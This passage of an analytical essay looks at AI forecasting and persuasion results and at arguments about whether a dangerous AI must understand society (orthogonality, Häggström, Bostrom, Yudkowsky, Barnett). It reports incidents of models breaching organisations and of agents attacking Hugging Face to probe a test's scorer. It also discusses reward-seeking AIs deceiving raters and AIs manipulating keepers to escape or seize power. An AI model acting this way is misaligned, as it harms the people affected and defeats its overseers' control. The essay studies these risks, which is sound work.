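| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros individually did better than every AI system, though. But on 5 September an AI won the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of the Cup's questions was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

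In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to matching the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his change of mind is consistent with the models' forecasting scores.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark made up entirely of questions about future events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI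 systems keep improving and making new forecasts.

The company has an interest in the matter, but its objection is reasonable. It reports another reasonable objection in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many superforecasters think that AI excels where there is plenty of numerical data, as with weather, sport or share prices, and struggles with geopolitics, where there is little. ForecastBench takes about half its question types from databases. Epoch AI lists share prices and economic statistics among these, and a model can predict next month's share price without any knowledge of history.

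The other questions come from prediction markets, and the models can start from the market's estimate. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, clearly beat the market price it was given. A system can score well on these questions by copying what other people think.

The Metaculus results are therefore the better evidence. The winning systems combine several language models, collect recent news and have the models debate the answer. Some developers also test their systems on past events, giving them only the information available beforehand, and adjust the instructions after comparing the forecasts with what happened. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

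Good forecasts don't require a deep grasp of history, however. If 15 of the last 100 comparable ceasefires lasted a year, a forecaster who gives the next one a 15 per cent chance of lasting that long will do well without knowing why any of the others broke down. AI systems can find and count such cases much faster than people. This method works least well for events with few precedents, such as most revolutions, and forecasting tournaments contain few questions about such events.

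### Arguing with world champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can also change people's minds. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people in Britain and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

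The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The others were top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with the control group.

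| Persuader | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

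In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The researchers found that the AI's speed and the length of its messages could explain its advantage over the champion debaters, without assuming that it understood its listeners better. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness,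 and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

The AI also didn't have to discover that facts persuade people, because earlier experiments had shown this and Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to rely on information. So the experiments are better evidence that the models can supply many relevant arguments quickly than that they have unusual insight into people.

But even the slowed-down AI did as well as some of the world's best debaters, who had been paid to prepare for 16 hours. To do that, it had to follow the other person's objections and choose facts that addressed them, which takes some predictive understanding but not interpretive understanding. The same sentence about what a vaccine costs might lead one man to donate because he feels guilty and another because he likes to think of himself as generous.

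The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, so the AI might do less well against a friend or someone speaking in person.

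### When people stop behaving as they used to

A model might succeed at all of this by repeating patterns from old text. If so, its forecasts would fail when a society changed, which is when an agent would most need them.

Many of these results concern things that happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have recalled them. These include Vivalt's economics trials, the live forecasting tournaments and the unpublished studies that GPT-4 predicted. The persuasion experiments involved new conversations, so a model couldn't have recalled the outcomes of those either. The American norm ratings are weaker evidence, because people gave them in January 2023, well before the models that Strimling and colleagues tested existed.

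These results show that the models didn't memorise the answers, but the models may still have relied on old patterns. An economics trial published in May 2026 took place in a society almost identical to the one described in the training text, and a pattern from 2024 will usually still hold two years later. Patterns may change over decades, and the models that Saha and colleagues tested tended to underestimate such changes.

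Forecasting systems can partly make up for old training data by reading the news, for example by learning that a government has just resigned. This helps once a change has begun and someone has reported it. It helps less with changes in what people privately think, such as those that come before a revolution and surprise neighbours and foreign governments alike.

People do badly at this too, and if Taylor is right, nobody can forecast a society exactly over the long run. A fair test would therefore compare models with people during an upheaval, on questions whose answers neither could have looked up. The tournaments may eventually provide such a test, but AI systems have been close to the best human forecasters only since the spring of 2026.

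## Does a dangerous intelligence have to understand society?

An AI that misread people whenever their society changed might still do a great deal of harm. AI safety researchers disagree about how much an AI would need to know about people to do such harm. If it would need a good grasp of human society, engineers make it safer by withholding information about people. If any system that understood people well would also care about them, the most capable systems should be the least worrying.

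### Bribing a Go player

In Müller and Cannon's reconstruction, the standard argument that AI threatens human existence has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together they seem to imply that an AI beyond our control could have a goal incompatible with our survival.

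Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first must refer to general intelligence, because a program that finds the best move within a fixed game, as AlphaZero does, won't escape anyone's control. The second must refer to instrumental intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent could ask whether its goal was worth having, just as a person brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop. So the conclusion follows only if the word keeps one meaning, and in that case one of the premises is false.

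In their army example, the general has the first kind of intelligence and the foot soldier has the second. In another example, an adult playing chess with a small child lets the child win because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy it. An AI that looked beyond the board for ways to win would widen its view in the same way, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would not widen its view further.

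Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win while switched off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them, or that some things matter more than Go. This division between the thoughts the program can have and those it can't seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

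Even the accessible thoughts require some knowledge of society. To plan a bribe, the program has to know what money is and that people sometimes accept it in return for losing. It also has to predict whether this opponent will accept, since a player who cares about her honour may report the offer instead. To bribe competently, it has to know that many people think bribery dishonourable, whether or not it objects to bribery itself. This supports Müller and Cannon's suspicion that superhuman skill at finding means would require an understanding of agents and their intentions. But it also makes the line look less arbitrary, because the program could know everything about honour without being motivated by it.

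One critic of the dilemma pointed to a version of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's formula. Such an agent isn't limited to board games, and it never questions its reward. Müller and Cannon had already noted that AIXI cannot revise its reward, so they would count it as merely instrumental. That classification seems fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent like AIXI could in theory reason about any means without ever reasoning about its ends. However, AIXI would need far more computation than anyone could supply, so it is weak evidence about the agents that companies will build.

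### Häggström and the paperclips

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives a fuller reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence, including reasoning about ethics, that wouldn't serve some goal.

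Häggström uses the standard example of a superintelligence whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which such an AI might fail to improve its goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, be able to but never do so, reflect but never revise the goal, or revise the goal but not act on the new one. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever human minds can. He rules out the last because an AI's goal is simply what its actions aim at. He thinks a superintelligence would probably reflect on its goal sometimes, though nobody knows how often.

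The remaining possibility is that the AI revises its goal. To judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would nearly always lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its old goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip maker adopts the new goal, but promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, if it does. The paperclip maker will agree because it expects more paperclips that way.

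The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't look beyond making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

He distinguishes two meanings of "accessible" when discussing the Go program's thoughts. A superintelligence could consider any proposition that humans can, including that killing everyone is bad, but it wouldn't necessarily conclude that the proposition was true. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false propositions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad" is also false if killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the program may well see that killing everyone is bad and still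 have no reason to care.

Häggström thinks that only what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order could change this. It claims that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent that knows them has to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubts that all three are true. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

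Even an AI that obeyed objective morality might not spare us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have a reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave us the Milky Way and use the other galaxies to produce pleasure.

Häggström has the better argument about definitions. An agent can understand every moral consideration that people raise and still keep a fixed goal, so the two premises are compatible. He is less convincing about whether real systems would have fixed goals. The paperclip maker compares everything by one number that somebody gave it. A language model, if it has goals at all, gets them from human writing and from training on scored answers, and nobody can inspect them directly. It might have several loosely held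 goals, which could change when it reflected on them, as people's do.

But a change of goals may not be an improvement. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström describes goals as moving through a space of possibilities until they settle. They can settle almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, and in only one place if the Tall Order is true. A third possibility is that there are a moderate number of end points, some good for people and some terrible. Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection leads to the good ones, and they can't show that just by pointing out that humans sometimes revise their goals.

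Häggström assumes, based on the definition of superintelligence, that the AI in his reply can think about anything we can, so it knows a great deal about human society. A system with much less social knowledge might also be dangerous, depending on the kind of harm.

### What different kinds of harm require

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would give an AI great power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI that was superhuman at manipulation could talk its keepers into letting it out of an isolated computer, recruit supporters or persuade a government to adopt a policy. The other abilities require less knowledge of people, and some require much less. The table gives a rough idea of how much of this knowledge the system would need in different cases.

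| Kind of harm | Least social understanding required |
|---|---|
| An AI runs dangerous machinery towards a badly chosen target | None |
| An AI breaks into computers through faults in software | A few facts about how people use and guard computers |
| An AI gains power and keeps it against opposition | Forecasts of what its opponents will do |
| An AI talks people into helping it | Forecasts of how particular listeners will react |
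| An AI keeps people's support while changing how they live | Probably also what the changes mean to them |

The first case is a large-scale industrial accident. A controller whose only information was temperatures and pressures could still poison a town. Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A person who wants to do harm can supply the social knowledge that the system lacks. For example, a narrow program for designing molecules needs no information about the people its user wants to harm.

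Breaking into computers also requires little insight into people, and the incidents of 2026 fit this. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test. The models mostly got in by technical means, so their great persuasive power played little part.

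Gaining power permanently is harder, because people can respond by cutting off the electricity, changing the passwords or sending in the army. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that AI systems would be especially dangerous if they outperformed the best humans at some tasks that bring power, made and carried out plans, and had what he calls strategic awareness. An AI has strategic awareness if it plans using a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

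This standard requires predictive understanding only of certain matters. A strategically aware AI has to know roughly what would lead its operators to turn it off, but it could be quite wrong about their religion. Interpretive understanding would help in situations with no precedent, though an AI that acted fast enough might not face many of them.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs with goals of their own to join human society instead of overthrowing its institutions. They would campaign for legal rights, then take jobs and trade their labour for property. He thinks this could leave humans better off on balance, because both sides gain from trade. Such an AI would need to know a lot about contracts, courts and what employers will tolerate. His argument gives some reason to hope that an AI that understands our institutions will use them peacefully. But that depends on the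 law remaining the easiest way for the AI to get what it wants, and understanding the law doesn't guarantee that.

A dangerous AI has to predict reasonably well what the people who could stop it will do, for as long as they can stop it, but it doesn't have to understand society in general.

### Knowing and caring

Writers at MIRI have long argued against the view that an AI that understands us well would be fairly safe because it would know what we meant by our instructions.

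Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a machine called the Outcome Pump that brings about any outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to get further from its centre. The machine might throw her out of the building. You wanted her alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so, and if you tried to specify everything you wanted, you would keep finding more conditions to add. The machine has a button to press if you regret your wish, but it makes sure you never press it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you.

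Unlike the Outcome Pump, which understands nothing, a superintelligence would know that you wanted your mother to survive. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, summarized this case as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that an AI could understand exactly what we meant and still pursue something else, because what it pursues depends on how its developers built it. He was answering the argument that an AI too stupid to understand the instruction "be friendly" is too stupid to be a threat, and that if an AI does understand it, we need only give the instruction.

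He was particularly worried about the order of events. Developers have to give an AI its goals while it is still simple, when neither they nor the AI can say precisely what people value. Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to know what the developers wanted and how much they regret their mistake. But it judges this knowledge by the goals it already has, so the developers' regret gives it no reason to change them.

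One critic thought that such an AI made no sense. If an AI with the goal of making humans happy put everyone on a drip of pleasure-giving drugs while they begged it to stop, it would have misunderstood "happy", one of the most discussed words in human literature. The critic asked how a mind that confused could get everything else right, including how to outwit people trying to unplug it.

The AI needn't be confused. Biologists understand that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives because they don't share evolution's "aim", so far as it has one. Similarly, an AI could write an excellent essay on happiness and then start fitting people with drips, because its developers had in fact trained it to produce a certain chemical state.

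There is also reason to expect an agent's knowledge to improve without its goals improving. An agent with false beliefs about people will make bad predictions, which give it evidence that something is wrong. But an agent that doesn't value people's welfare can predict their behavior as well as anyone, so learning more about the world doesn't correct its indifference.

The critic has a point about systems that work by interpreting instructions. If an AI's goal really is to do what its developers mean, a better understanding of what they mean makes it safer. The disagreement is about how hard it is to give an AI that goal.

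### What GPT-4 changed

Language models made this argument more pressing, because they could discuss ethics sensibly long before anyone had built a superintelligence. In October 2023, people argued at length over Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

Barnett thought MIRI's researchers had expected two separate difficulties: specifying what people value in a form that others could consult, and making an AI pursue it. He didn't accuse them of thinking that an AI would fail to understand human values. In his view, GPT-4 had largely overcome the first difficulty, because you could describe an outcome to it and ask whether it was good or bad, and its answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He considered this better than an AI that merely understood human values, since such an AI might lie about what it knew or say nothing.

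One of Barnett's examples came from a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. In a Disney film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this a fairly realistic portrayal of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at a task like that.

Yudkowsky replied, in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He meant the wish about the burning building to show how detailed our wants are. All of that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, which is a different and harder job than getting it into the AI's predictions.

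Someone summed up Barnett's position as a very short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. A sceptic answered that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and would know almost nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making it.

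Another participant's way of putting the question helps to separate the two sides. Let V be what people value and M the AI's picture of the world. K(V) is the length of the shortest full description of V, and K(V | M) is the length of the description that is still needed once the AI has M. Someone who knows a village can find a house from the words "third past the church", though a stranger would need a map. In the same way, a model that has read millions of moral arguments may need only a short pointer to what people value, so that

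K(V | M) is much smaller than K(V).

This is good news, but the same knowledge also shortens the descriptions of other goals, such as R, to get high ratings from people. V and R lead to the same actions in nearly every case that developers can check. They differ when a bad result looks good, because raters will usually give it a high mark. If R is easier to reach through training than V, the developers may get an AI that pursues ratings, and its behaviour will look fine until it finds a way to deceive them. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face is a small warning of this. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, though they could presumably have explained why nobody would approve.

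The participants also disagreed about which concepts matter. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to have values such as making little impact on the world and accepting correction from its developers. He argued that these play no part in ordinary human life, so a model couldn't absorb them from human writing. Another participant replied that people do write about them, at least in discussions like theirs. That seems right, but a model can learn much less from a few discussions than from the whole literature on honesty.

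Barnett's strongest point is about timing. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 before it matched humans at science. The old argument assumed that an AI would come to understand us only after its goals had become fixed. With language models, the understanding comes first, and developers can use it in later training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but that learning the concept this early makes the concept more likely to shape the model's motivations.

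A year later, Barnett argued more simply that language models usually do what their users mean, rather than following instructions to an absurd literal extreme. This was a fair description of chatbots, and it is evidence against the picture of AI as an enchanted broom. It is weaker evidence about agents that work for hours towards a score. A model's judgments about what is good are also only as reliable as its knowledge of the people concerned. GPT-4 may have been a decent guide to what people in Ohio value, but even later models underestimated how much everyday norms differ between societies.

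### Steering people without knowing what matters to them

An AI with only factual and predictive understanding of a society could influence its members very effectively and still be wrong about what they care about. For example, a system might manage housing for old people with the aim of keeping them satisfied. It correctly predicts that most widows will agree to leave their homes if a nurse asks them in front of their children. They sign, and three months later they write on a form that they are content. The system has succeeded by every measure it has. Someone who understood the widows would know that they agreed to leave, and later said they were content, because they didn't want to be a burden.

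This system has no harmful intent, if it has intentions at all, and more forms wouldn't correct it. It learns what people say and do in response to its actions, not what they would want if they knew all the facts and had time to think. People rarely get the chance to find out what they would want under those conditions, so the records a forecaster learns from contain little evidence of it. An AI that treats people as obstacles has even less reason to consider this, because it needs to know only what they will believe and do.

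Interpretive understanding therefore matters most for an AI that is trying to help. It would let the housing system notice what the widows weren't telling it. The same understanding would make an AI that was indifferent to them better at getting their signatures. This is why people who want to keep models of humans out of AI and people who want AI to understand us as deeply as possible can both claim to be working for safety.

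### Whether deeper understanding would change an AI's goals

Perhaps an AI that really understood people's grief couldn't remain indifferent to it. Müller and Cannon trace this hope to Kant, who held that a more rational being sees more clearly what is right and is more strongly moved to do it. David Hume, by contrast, thought that a belief can't make anyone act without a relevant desire. If he is right, an AI could learn everything about grief and still not want to prevent it.

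Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some beliefs could, it might be possible to build an agent unmoved by them, or one with a desire strong enough to override them. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone whose argument relies on an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation has to show that such an AI is possible and that it would still be driven enough to be a threat.

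Human beings provide some evidence that an intelligence could understand what an act means to people without sharing their concerns. A con man has to understand trust, shame and loneliness unusually well, and he uses that understanding to rob people. Torturers have studied what their prisoners held sacred to learn what would humiliate them most. Historians can explain why a crowd enjoyed a public hanging without wanting to attend one.

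Getting to know people often makes us kinder to them, but humans start with a capacity for sympathy, which knowledge can awaken or direct, and a machine might have none. Hume's explanation of morality similarly relies on feelings that he thought nearly all humans share.

The hope is more plausible if understanding a society requires taking part in it. On that account, an AI couldn't fully understand us until it had lived among people who corrected it and had something of its own at stake. That upbringing might shape what it wanted as well as what it knew. But an AI could become dangerous long before then, since it can break into computers or predict its overseers without such an upbringing. Being raised among people wouldn't guarantee good intentions either, since most con men grew up in families.
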